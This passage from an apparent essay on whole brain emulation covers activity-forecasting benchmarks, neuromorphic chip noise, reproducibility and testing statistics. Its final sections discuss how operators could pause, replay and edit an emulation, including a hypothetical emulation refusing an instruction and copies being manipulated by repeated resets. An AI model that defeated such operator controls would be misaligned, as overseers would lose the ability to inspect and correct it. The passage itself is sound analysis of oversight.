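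They held the fish's head still for two hours and projected moving patterns around it. The fish could still move its tail, and the patterns reacted to its attempts to swim. A microscope filmed calcium activity across the brain, taking 0.914 seconds for each complete scan. Software identified 71,721 probable neurons. A model receives either the last 4 scans (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and has to predict the next 32, roughly half a minute. The score at each step ahead is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity:

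error at step h = average over neurons and starting times of |predicted − recorded|

The team's simplest forecasts show how quickly a neuron's present activity stops being informative. They average the neuron's recent activity and assume it will continue at that level. After the first few steps, a long average predicts better than a short one. In the version with four minutes of history, the team used the average of the last 4 scans for the first ten steps (about nine seconds) and the average of the last 128 scans (about two minutes) for the rest.

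A standard formula for fading memory shows why. If a neuron's activity drifts back towards its long-run average and keeps a fraction r of its deviation at each step, the best forecast h steps ahead is

forecast = average + r^h × (present value − average)

If r is 0.8, an invented value, and a neuron is 10 units above its average, the forecast is 8 units above average after one step, 1.1 after ten and 0.01 after 32. By then the forecaster can only predict the average, however well they measured the starting point.

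The fish recordings are too slow to show individual spikes, so the nine-second figure measures something different from the 40 milliseconds in which two runs of the simulated rat cortex lost most of their similarity.

Trained models generally beat the simple forecasts, though Lueckmann and colleagues found plenty of room for improvement. A network that works directly on the three-dimensional video did best overall. Several of the other models forecast each neuron only from its own past, and the team suspects that even the models that could use information from other neurons used too little of it. One difficulty is the limited amount of data. A model in which every neuron could influence every other would have 71,721², or about 5.1 billion, connection strengths to determine. That is about nine times the number of measurements in the whole recording, which is 7,879 × 71,721, or about 565 million.

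In one part of the experiment, light and dark images alternated every 30 seconds, so a forecaster who knew the schedule could predict some of the brain's activity without knowing its current state. The team allows models to use the schedule, and it includes a simple forecast based on repeated stimuli to show how much of the activity can be predicted this way. It also kept one of the nine conditions out of training entirely, to test whether models can predict activity in conditions they were not trained on.

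The benchmark can't yet show why forecasts fail, because chance, chaos and unmeasured influences would all make the error grow. Lueckmann and colleagues are also reconstructing the connectome of the same fish from electron microscope images. Modellers would then have both the wiring and the activity of one vertebrate brain, and could test whether the wiring extends the forecasts. It probably will, at least for the first seconds, if it reduces the 5.1 billion possible connections to the much smaller number that exist.

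### Digital twins of the human brain

Researchers cannot record thousands of single neurons across the brain of a healthy volunteer, so digital twins of human brains rely mostly on brain scans. In March 2026 Meta announced TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to images, sounds and language. The company trained it on data from more than 700 people and says the model can predict responses for new people, languages and tasks without further training.

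Other human twins contain a simple model of the brain's mechanism. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes personal models of 6,986 people, each with 90 connected brain regions. The researchers adjusted each model until its simulated signal resembled the person's fMRI scan. In a comparison of 2,018 people, the personal models fitted about 12% better than models of the group. The adjusted values also had an average correlation of 0.266 with the volume of grey matter in each region, which the researchers had not used to fit the models. This is some evidence that the values reflect biology, but the correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

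Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the most ambitious plan so far, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, on 2 November 2026. The team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person (Mesa, 2026, *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*). TRIBE v2 used just over 1,000 hours from about 720 people, or less than an hour and a half each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary Stevens, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project. Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

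The project will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine can locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but tracks it slowly. A wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields neurons produce can track activity to the millisecond but locates its source poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team promises to make its data and models freely available to researchers.

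The institute's boldest proposal is the "super-resolution" hypothesis, that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, could show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner does, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The difficulty is that different patterns of activity can produce the same pair of recordings. Suppose one patch of cortex has an activity of 10 at one moment and 0 at the next, while its neighbour has 0 and then 10. A scanner that blurs time would record a total of 10 for each patch, and a scanner that blurs space would record a total of 10 for each moment. Both would record the same totals if the patches had been active in the opposite order, or if each had stayed at 5 throughout.

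Real scanners blur less completely than this, and other information could show which patch came first, for example if people behaved differently depending on the order. But the model would then be inferring the detail from its other data and assumptions. Checking the result would require invasive recordings, such as those from patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The team also plans to record each task with the two scanners one after the other, so it can combine only the part of the response that repeats.

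Mesa reported doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility at its launch. The project had not begun recruiting. Chan (2026) wrote in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* on 11 November that the team was waiting for an ethics board's approval.

### Prediction and explanation

Tolias's group is scaling up its work on animals. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks with about a billion parameters, trained on what an animal sees, what its neurons do and how it behaves. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that several well-funded teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the models will explain anything. Bing Wen Brunton, whose team put a worm's connectome in a fly's body, debated this with Patrick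 Mineault, who examined the fly demonstrations, in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. They also debated whether understanding a brain requires modelling its body.

The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* argues that more data will not be enough if laboratories measure things differently. For example, a small voltage arises where the fluid in a recording electrode meets the fluid around the cell. Some laboratories correct for it and others don't, so their recorded voltages can differ by 10 to 15 mV. For the point neuron described earlier, whose threshold was 15 mV above rest, a shift that size would be most of the distance to a spike. According to the essay, many current models predict familiar data well but fail when the laboratory, intervention or mechanism is new. Its author has a commercial interest in the argument, because he founded a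 company that developed a data management platform, but the voltage problem is real. Wang's success with new mice does not contradict him, since the same group recorded all the animals.

The failure with new interventions matters most for Stanford's medical aims. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, told Chan that the team wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to bring it into a healthy state. The right treatment depends on which region drives which, and as with the worm, recordings of undisturbed activity may not show that. The team plans to test its model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. To test whether the model can answer Yamins's question, the team would also have to predict the effect of stimulating a particular region and then stimulate that region in a person.

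## Neural chips that do not repeat a run exactly

The models described so far run on ordinary computers, which can repeat a run exactly if the programmer is careful enough. Some neuromorphic chips cannot, because their designers gave up exact repetition for speed or lower power use. The clearest example is BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University on which no program calculates the neurons' voltages.

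### Circuits in place of calculations

Each neuron on a BrainScaleS chip is a small analog circuit. A capacitor, which stores electric charge, represents the cell membrane, and the voltage across it represents the neuron's voltage. Charge leaks away through a second component, and arriving spikes add pulses of current. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the circuit sends out a digital spike and resets. In its simplest setting, the circuit follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with a time constant equal to the capacitance divided by the leak conductance (how easily charge leaks away). Neurons on the second-generation chip, BrainScaleS-2, have extra circuits that let them fire in bursts or gradually fire more slowly under a steady current (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022, *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*).

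A computer solves such an equation step by step, but on the chip current flows in all the neurons at once. Because the components are so small, the chip runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, however large the network is. A year of experience would take less than nine hours, compared with 65 years for the Fudan simulation at its fastest.

The networks on these chips are tiny compared with a human brain. According to *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023), a BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each. *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018) describes the first generation, which put 384 chips with a total of 196,608 neuron circuits on one silicon wafer 20 cm across. Each of those circuits has only 220 synapses, and matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 437,000 wafers.

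Engineers call a run on such a chip an "emulation" because the circuit physically follows the model neuron's equation. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the run may emulate the model neuron, but it emulates a brain only if the wiring and cell properties match that brain's.

### Differences between circuits and between runs

Two circuits of the same design never behave exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small differences between their transistors. Engineers call these differences fixed-pattern noise, and they stay the same from run to run. Billaudelle and colleagues measured 128 neurons and found that at the slowest setting the membrane time constant was 915 ± 140 microseconds, a variation of about 15%.

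When a neuron is near its firing threshold, such differences can determine whether it fires. Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*, saw this on Spikey, an older Heidelberg chip that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. In an uncorrected network, 37% of the neurons never fired, while many others fired more than 60 times a second.

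Engineers can remove much of this variation through calibration, measuring each circuit and adjusting its settings. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) report in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* that calibration brought time constants to within 5% of their targets on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons. Pfeil's team gave every Spikey neuron a steady current and adjusted its leak until the neuron fired at the intended rate. The spread in firing rates fell from 35.1 to 0.9 spikes a second, and in the connected network the share of silent neurons fell to 8%.

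However, the team adjusted only one number per neuron, so an error in the leak probably cancels errors elsewhere in the same circuit. Circuits that match under a steady current may still respond differently to other input, as with the two worm neurons whose gains could be swapped.

Calibration can't remove variation that changes over time. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, neighbouring circuits interfere with each other, and the stored settings drift. Wunderlich and colleagues sent the same 20 spikes through the same synapse repeatedly, without changing any setting, and the neuron's voltage and spike count still varied from trial to trial.

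To measure the effect, Pfeil and colleagues recorded the spikes in a network of 192 neurons, disconnected the neurons, and replayed each neuron's input to it 25 times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between trials was 0.96 for the voltages but 0.72 for the spikes, which shifted by a few milliseconds of the model's time. As Carandini found in living visual cortex, the firing threshold turns small differences in voltage into larger differences in firing.

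In a connected network, each shifted spike also changes the input to other neurons. The team could not start two such runs from the same state, and could record the voltage of only one neuron at a time. Nolte's experiment with simulated cortex would be impossible on this chip, because it depended on saving the whole network and restarting it.

### Learning with a noisy chip

Wunderlich's team put the noise to use. They taught the prototype a simple version of the video game Pong, in which the network moves a paddle to stay under a ball. After each attempt, the chip changed each synapse by

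change = learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × coincidence

where the coincidence measures how often the receiving neuron fired just after the sending one. With a learning rate of 0.1, an expected reward of 0.6 and a coincidence of 0.5, a reward of 1 strengthens the synapse by 0.02 and a reward of 0.2 weakens it by 0.02. The rule works only if the network sometimes tries a different move, and here the variation came from the chip's own electrical noise. The chip learned at least ten times faster than a software version and used about a thousandth of the energy.

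A seeded generator could have supplied the variation, as it could for the learning rule that Feng and Du proposed. The result that matters more for copying a trained network is that learning also compensated for differences between circuits, by adjusting the synapses to suit how easily each neuron fired. The trained synapse strengths therefore fit one chip and would probably work less well on another until that chip had some training of its own. The team found that general settings, such as the learning rate, did carry over between chips.

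### SpiNNaker and its lost messages

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is digital, and its neurons are ordinary programs. *Building on models* reports that the design can connect up to a million simple processor cores. Each core simulates a group of neurons on its own timer and sends spikes as small messages to other cores, which handle them on arrival. If a receiving core stays busy for too long, the machine drops the message.

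SpiNNaker loses spikes in a way that only slightly resembles real synapses, which also fail to transmit many spikes. It has the most trouble when many messages arrive at once, so it is likely to lose spikes when many neurons fire together. Whether a message arrives also depends on small timing differences between cores, which no random seed controls.

In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) tested whether SpiNNaker can be trusted by running the same model on it and on a computer cluster with NEST, a widely used simulation program. The model represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses.

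SpiNNaker lost messages at first. It stopped losing them after the team made each core wait a random time at the start of every step, spaced out the messages, and ran the model 20 times slower than real time. The comparison therefore shows how accurate SpiNNaker is when every spike arrives, but is little evidence of its accuracy when some are lost.

The team could not compare the spikes one by one, because each run drew its wiring and starting voltages from a different seed. Neuron 5,000 in one run had no counterpart in the other. Instead they compared the model's eight groups of neurons on three statistics:

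| Statistic | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | spikes per second for each neuron | 36 spikes in 9 seconds give a rate of 4 |
| Irregularity | variation in the time between spikes, divided by its average | intervals that alternate between 5 and 15 ms score 0.5; equal intervals score 0 |
| Correlation | how far two neurons tend to fire in the same 2 ms | 1 for identical spike trains, about 0 for unrelated ones |

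For each statistic they measured the difference between two distributions as

D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

where P is the share of neurons in each range of values in a very precise NEST run, and Q is the share in the run under test. If half of the neurons fire slowly in the precise run and 60% do in the other, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Identical distributions give 0.

The differences between SpiNNaker and NEST were about as large as those between NEST runs that differed only in their seeds. This is the right standard for a model with random wiring, since one random draw is as good as another, but it would be far too weak for a copy of a particular brain. Swapping the firing rates of two neurons in the same group would not change the distribution of rates, although in a real brain those neurons might do quite different things.

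### Rounding and the order of additions

Using the same seeds would not have made the spikes match, because SpiNNaker stores the strength of a synapse as a whole number of small units. With units of 1/1,024, a typical strength of 0.0878 becomes 89/1,024, or 0.0869, which is 1% too weak.

The order of additions matters too, as the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 showed at the start. To see what it can do to a neuron, take a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

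(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, so both small inputs disappear. A neuron with these inputs and a threshold of 100.5 would fire only in the second case. Real computers keep about 7 digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so the errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

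SpiNNaker avoids this particular problem because it adds whole numbers of units. These sums require no rounding, so the total is the same whatever order the numbers are added in, as long as it fits in the memory set aside for it.

*Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) reports simulations of the same cortical circuit on FPGAs, chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture, this time with the same seeds as NEST. The double-precision versions reproduced every NEST spike over ten seconds of brain time. The single-precision versions did not, mainly because they added the inputs in a different order.

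The perfect match is possible because the leak in this model pulls two slightly different voltages back together as long as the neurons receive the same input. A rounding error usually dies out unless it moves a spike into a different time step. This differs from the simple formula for chaos used earlier, in which even the smallest difference always grows exponentially.

A rough estimate shows how rare that is. Suppose a voltage rises by 0.1 mV in the step where it crosses the threshold. In single precision, the last digit of a voltage near −65 mV is worth about 0.000008 mV, so roughly one spike in 12,500 would land in a different step. By van Albada's figures, the circuit produces about 2.5 million spikes in ten seconds, so about 200 would move, and each could set off further changes. In double precision the odds are about one in seven trillion, and probably none would move. More spikes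 could move in a longer run, a larger network or a more detailed neuron model.

The single-precision runs still had nearly the same statistics as NEST, while two NEST runs with different seeds differed much more from each other. This makes sense because a new seed also changes the wiring, while rounding changes only the activity.

The same problem affects programs other than brain models. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that changes in the order of additions can make otherwise identical runs of a large parallel program differ substantially, and that training deep neural networks is extremely sensitive to these changes.

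Some engineers add randomness to the rounding. With stochastic rounding, a computer that keeps only whole numbers rounds 2.3 to 3 in 30% of cases and to 2 in the rest, so the errors average out instead of building up in one direction. Schöfmann and colleagues tested this on the cortical circuit with 16-bit numbers and consider it workable for chips that support it.

### Randomness from a deterministic network

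Some networks need noise to work. The Sudoku network of Habenschuss and colleagues, for instance, uses it to move from one possible solution to the next. Modellers usually give each neuron its own source of random numbers, but these sources take up space and use energy on a chip, and nobody knows where a brain would get so many independent ones. In *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (2019), Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues tested whether a second network with no randomness of its own could supply the noise.

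They started from the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on with a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−h))

where h is the unit's total input. An input of 0 gives a 50% chance and an input of 2 gives 88%. A deterministic unit that switches on whenever its input plus some noise exceeds zero behaves in almost the same way.

Many units have to share a limited pool of noise sources. In one of the team's tests, each unit received noise from 200 of the 222 sources, so any two units had about 180 in common. The shared noise made the units switch on and off together, and the network spent the wrong proportion of its time in each state.

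Jordan and colleagues replaced the independent sources with a network of deterministic neurons dominated by inhibition. When some neurons become more active, the resulting inhibition quiets others, so their activity is slightly negatively correlated on average. This cancels the correlation that units get from sharing sources. Suppose unit A adds up sources 1 and 2, and unit B adds up sources 2 and 3, each with a variance of 1. If the sources are independent, the covariance of A and B is 1, because both include source 2. If every pair of sources has a covariance of −1/3, the three pairs contribute −1 and the total is 0. Both units still receive plenty of noise, but it is no longer correlated between them.

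With this network as the source, the errors were nearly as small as when every unit had its own private noise. A few hundred neurons could supply noise to networks of thousands of units. The method also worked for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and for a network trained to generate handwritten digits, with odd digits appearing twice as often as even ones. It failed when the source network was too densely connected, because the source's activity then froze or synchronised.

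The simpler version of the model is not entirely deterministic, because the program randomly chooses which unit to update next. The spiking neurons don't need this random choice, so they are the better evidence. The team had not yet run the whole scheme on a neuromorphic chip, but Pfeil's experiments had shown that inhibition also cancels shared input on one such chip, Spikey.

An engineer who could see only the receiving network would have to describe it with probabilities, even though the two networks together are deterministic and their starting state is enough to replay every "random" event on a digital computer. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that any noise a copied brain needs does not have to be truly random.

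It does not show that brains produce their noise this way. Tom Tetzlaff, one of the researchers, said in Forschungszentrum Jülich's *“Noisy” Chips* (2020) that single cells in isolation are deterministic. That fits the recordings by Mainen and Sejnowski, but Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked the synapses, which were the main source of noise in Nolte's simulation.

### The largest machines

In 2025 Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab presented Darwin Monkey. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes it as running billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. In July 2026 a team at Peking University announced a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array and is meant to model brain structures in real time. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports the team's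 claim that it is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip from 2020.

Neither machine is known to have run an emulation of a particular brain, and SpiNNaker is still far from the scale of a human brain. Van Albada's model used 1,934 cores, or one for every 40 neurons. At that rate, a million cores would hold about 40 million neurons, and a human brain would need more than 2,000 machines of that size. However, the team expected better software to fit the model onto about 320 cores.

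Researchers have come closer to copying real circuits on a much smaller scale. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes a model of an insect's navigation circuit on BrainScaleS-2. The team calibrated some of the model's neurons to fire in proportion to excitation × (1 − inhibition). The neurons had to match well only around the middle of their range, so the circuit could tolerate some of the chip's variation.

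Cortical Labs, an Australian company, uses living cells. In August 2026 it presented a server rack in Singapore with the National University of Singapore and the data centre operator DayOne. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack has 20 units, each with about 800,000 human neurons grown from stem cells on a chip whose electrodes stimulate the cells and record their responses. The partners have published no benchmarks. These neurons are not a model of anything, and nobody can save their state, reset them or copy what they have learned into another dish. They work for about six months, and then the operators have to replace them with untrained cells.

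## How unpredictability changes understanding, testing and control

An investigator could rerun a perfectly repeatable copy of a brain, stop it anywhere and look at every part, which might make it seem easy to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of access on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. They studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience, as if it were a brain.

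### A chip studied as a brain

Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They used this map to build a simulator that runs old video games and outputs the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. The chip is deterministic and has only one kind of transistor, and they could change any part of it.

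They also knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. A separate unit does the arithmetic with adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to find out whether the methods would lead an investigator towards this description.

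| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "types", including one that stores the chip's state | there is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 that all three games need and 1,565 that none needs | what the transistors do |
| Relating activity to the picture | a few transistors that respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | the examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
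| Averaging activity over regions | rhythms that resemble brain waves | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking which region's past helps predict another's future | some true influences, such as registers on the accumulator, where results collect | the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six signals | signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | how the chip carries out an instruction |

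Removing transistors gave the most misleading result. At most 385 transistors were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding two digits, and a game fails without one only because it happens to need that job while starting up. An investigator might wrongly call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

A complete wiring map, complete recordings and exact repeatability did not produce an explanation, so making a brain emulation deterministic would not by itself make it understandable. Conversely, Spaun's designers understand it even though its spikes change with the random seed.

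One objection to Jonas and Kording's paper is that methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and they evolved instead of being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains, which also contain regions with mixed functions and rhythms whose meaning is uncertain. Neither side can settle the question without testing the methods on a brain that somebody already understands.

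Another reply is that the experiments were poor. The team simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording themselves say they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also used well-established methods, and acknowledge that newer ones might help. The paper is therefore good evidence that complete data don't make the usual methods trustworthy, but weak evidence that no method could work. The study also didn't compare the chip with a random version, so it doesn't show how much randomness adds to the difficulty.

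### Why one matching run proves little

Two runs of the same simulated cortex lost most of their similarity within about 40 milliseconds, so even a flawless copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original spike for spike. Comparing single decisions instead can also mislead testers.

Suppose a woman has tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and chance events in her brain decide which. A perfect copy has its own chance events and also picks tea 70% of the time. On any given morning the two agree if both pick tea or both pick coffee:

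0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If a woman picks tea on 70% of mornings, a crude copy that always picks tea will match her choice 70% of the time. A perfect copy would match less often, because its choices vary as hers do, so the crude copy would score higher on a test that counts matches. Testers can identify the better copy by comparing how often each drink comes up over many mornings, because the perfect copy picks tea 70% of the time, as she does, and the crude one 100%. The problem with counting matches also affects models trained to predict an average response, like the digital twin of mouse visual cortex.

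Matching frequencies isn't enough either, because two models can produce the same behaviour from different causes, as the two worm neurons with swapped gains did. Testers also have to change something, such as the amount of sleep, a drug or the activity of one group of neurons, and see whether the frequencies shift in the copy as they do in the original. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and calls for tests that include a body and responses to controlled disturbances. Its scale for a model's outputs also covers whether the model works in situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years, the last of which would take years to test at normal speed.

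The 2008 roadmap concentrates on scanning methods that destroy the brain, so testers would have to collect everything they wanted to know about a human original before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if testers recorded the sensory input, they could play exactly the same input to different versions of an emulation. They also suggest building one model in the finest possible detail and simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes, which would show how much detail the copy needs. This test doesn't require the original, but it assumes that the detailed model was right.

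### How many runs a test needs

Rare behaviours call for many runs. Say an emulation does something dangerous in 1% of runs. The chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, and the testers want this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need 299 runs if it occurs in 1% of runs, 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%, and about three million if it occurs in one run in a million.

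A behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear repeatedly in use. If it occurs in 0.1% of runs, testers have a 74% chance of not seeing it in 299 runs. Over 10,000 later conversations, an emulation that passed this test would show the behaviour about ten times on average.

The calculation requires independent runs. Running the same program 299 times from the same state, with the same seed and input, produces identical runs that count as only one. The testers have to change the seed or, if the model is chaotic but contains no random events, vary the starting state slightly. Even then, they learn little about one conversation from 299 runs of another.

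Computing time is another obstacle. At its fastest, Fudan University's simulation takes 65 minutes to simulate one minute of brain activity, so 299 one-minute runs would occupy its 14,012 graphics chips for about thirteen and a half days.

Comparing a copy with a person is even harder. If the person does something 20% of the time and the copy does it 30% of the time, a standard test needs about 290 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers can restart the copy from the same moment for every trial. With the person, they would have to pool results from situations that are only roughly alike, and the person would remember the earlier ones.

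### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a graded list of criteria, which helps to separate claims that the word "copy" runs together.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | an inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | a high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain |
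| 2 | Brain database | the scan and the parts list combined |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | a substantial range of activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | the full range of the species' behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual emulation | activity closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
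| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | the ability to fill a social role, such as a job, and in the limit to pass for the original among people who knew them |
| 6b | Mind emulation | conscious experience of the kind the original would have |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are only milestones toward emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave 6a to 6c aside because those levels are hard to define and test. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, an interview with the neuroscientist, Muehlhauser (2014) used 6a as his working definition of an emulation to set aside questions of consciousness. That makes sense for a discussion of what emulations could do, but a copy could meet the 6a definition without settling whether it was conscious.

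No level requires identical spikes. Level 5 requires a ranking, which testers can establish even if the copy is chaotic. They could measure how much the original's activity differs between two days, how much the copy's differs from the original's, and how much the copy's differs from other people's. If those differences were 10, 14 and at least 40, the copy would pass. It would also pass with 10, 35 and 40, because a bad copy can still resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else. The original's day-to-day variation is a better standard, much as van Albada's team judged the SpiNNaker chip by how far ordinary runs differed from each other.

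### Whether a copy that diverges has failed

By Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, a copy may diverge from the original as long as it does what the original might have done. The two would start from different states anyway, because the scanning methods in the roadmap record the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity. The copy would probably have forgotten the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom don't think this would destroy the person, since people have woken from comas and have recovered after near-drowning in cold water briefly stopped their brain activity.

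Different chance events would have led a person to a different life, and we wouldn't usually say that she had therefore stopped being herself. The same reasoning answers a critic who objects that copying her has failed if chance events help to make her decisions, because a copy with different chance events will turn into somebody else. A copy that never diverged would also be a strange thing to want, because it would need exactly the same surroundings and experiences as the original and would have to stop when she died.

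I find no flaw in that reply as far as chance is concerned, but it makes errors harder to recognise.

Suppose the copy becomes short-tempered after a month. The cause could be chance, a wrong rule for how its synapses change, or distress at finding itself a copy. Its makers could run many copies from the same scan with different random seeds. Chance would be a good explanation if only a few became short-tempered, but not if nearly all did. In that case, the makers would still have to work out whether the model was faulty or the copies were understandably distressed. If the copies are conscious, this experiment would also mean making many people miserable to find the cause.

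How far the copies drift apart in character depends on whether small differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a laser, whose light physicists can predict without following each atom, with a turbulent fluid, where small-scale motion keeps changing the large-scale flow. If character is like the laser's light, copies could have quite different spikes and still be recognisably the same person. Nobody has tested this in a brain model, because no existing model has a character.

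### Pausing, saving, replaying and editing

Sandberg and Bostrom imagine surrounding an emulation with software that allocates computing power, collects diagnostic information, makes backups and keeps intruders out. The control this software gives operators depends more on the hardware than on whether the model contains random events.

| Means of control | Digital machine with recorded seeds and a fixed order of additions | Analog chip |
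|---|---|---|
| Pausing | exact, between two time steps | operators can switch it off, but the voltages leak away |
| Saving the state | complete, given enough storage | operators can keep the synapse settings but cannot capture every voltage at one moment |
| Replaying | identical every time | similar at best, because the electrical noise is new each time |
| Editing | any neuron or synapse | the settings only, with effects that vary from chip to chip |
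| Limiting inputs | possible | possible |

Operators therefore lose almost no control when a simulation uses seeded randomness, as long as they also save the current state of every random number generator. They can still pause and save a digital machine that loses messages or adds numbers in a varying order, but its replays may drift from the original run.

If a network has 100 trillion synapses that change with experience, and each synapse's strength takes 4 bytes to store, one saved state needs at least 400 terabytes. So operators would probably save a state only occasionally, record all inputs with their exact timing, and recompute what happened in between. They would need the recorded inputs because a person who talked to the emulation wouldn't repeat the conversation exactly.

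Suppose an emulation refuses an instruction, and its operators replay the last ten minutes. They get the same refusal and can inspect every neuron involved, which no psychologist can do with a person. To find the cause, they silence a small group of neurons and replay again, and the emulation obeys. This doesn't show that those neurons caused the refusal, because in a chaotic network any edit changes all the later spikes. If the emulation refuses in only 40% of runs from that saved state, an edit that did nothing except reshuffle the spikes would make the refusal disappear 60% of the time. To test whether those neurons matter, the operators have to compare how often the emulation refuses in many runs with the edit and in many runs with an equally large edit somewhere irrelevant.

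Exact replay can explain a past event, but it can forecast a new one only if operators know every future input. They could save the emulation before a meeting and run it ahead to see what it would do, but the forecast would fail as soon as somebody at the real meeting said something unexpected. Repeating the run with many random seeds and many versions of the meeting would give the odds of different behaviours. Those odds may be good enough for some purposes, though the calculations about rare behaviour apply here too.

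Operators can restrict what an emulation senses and does even if it isn't deterministic and they don't understand how it works, so this method of control works on any hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the simulated surroundings as the most convenient place to connect an emulation to the outside world, and operators could also filter information there. They can't cut off everything, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Inputs can also be used to manipulate an emulation. Researchers have already used models to design images that activate chosen neurons in living animals, and someone with a saved copy of a person could try thousands of arguments on it, resetting it each time, until one worked.

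Ordinary AI systems have a milder version of the replay problem. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable next token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests from different users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The same set of requests would produce the same answers, but a single user can't see or control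 the other requests. When the team rewrote the routines to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten routines took 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a program for running language models.

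### Whether emulations would be safer than other AI

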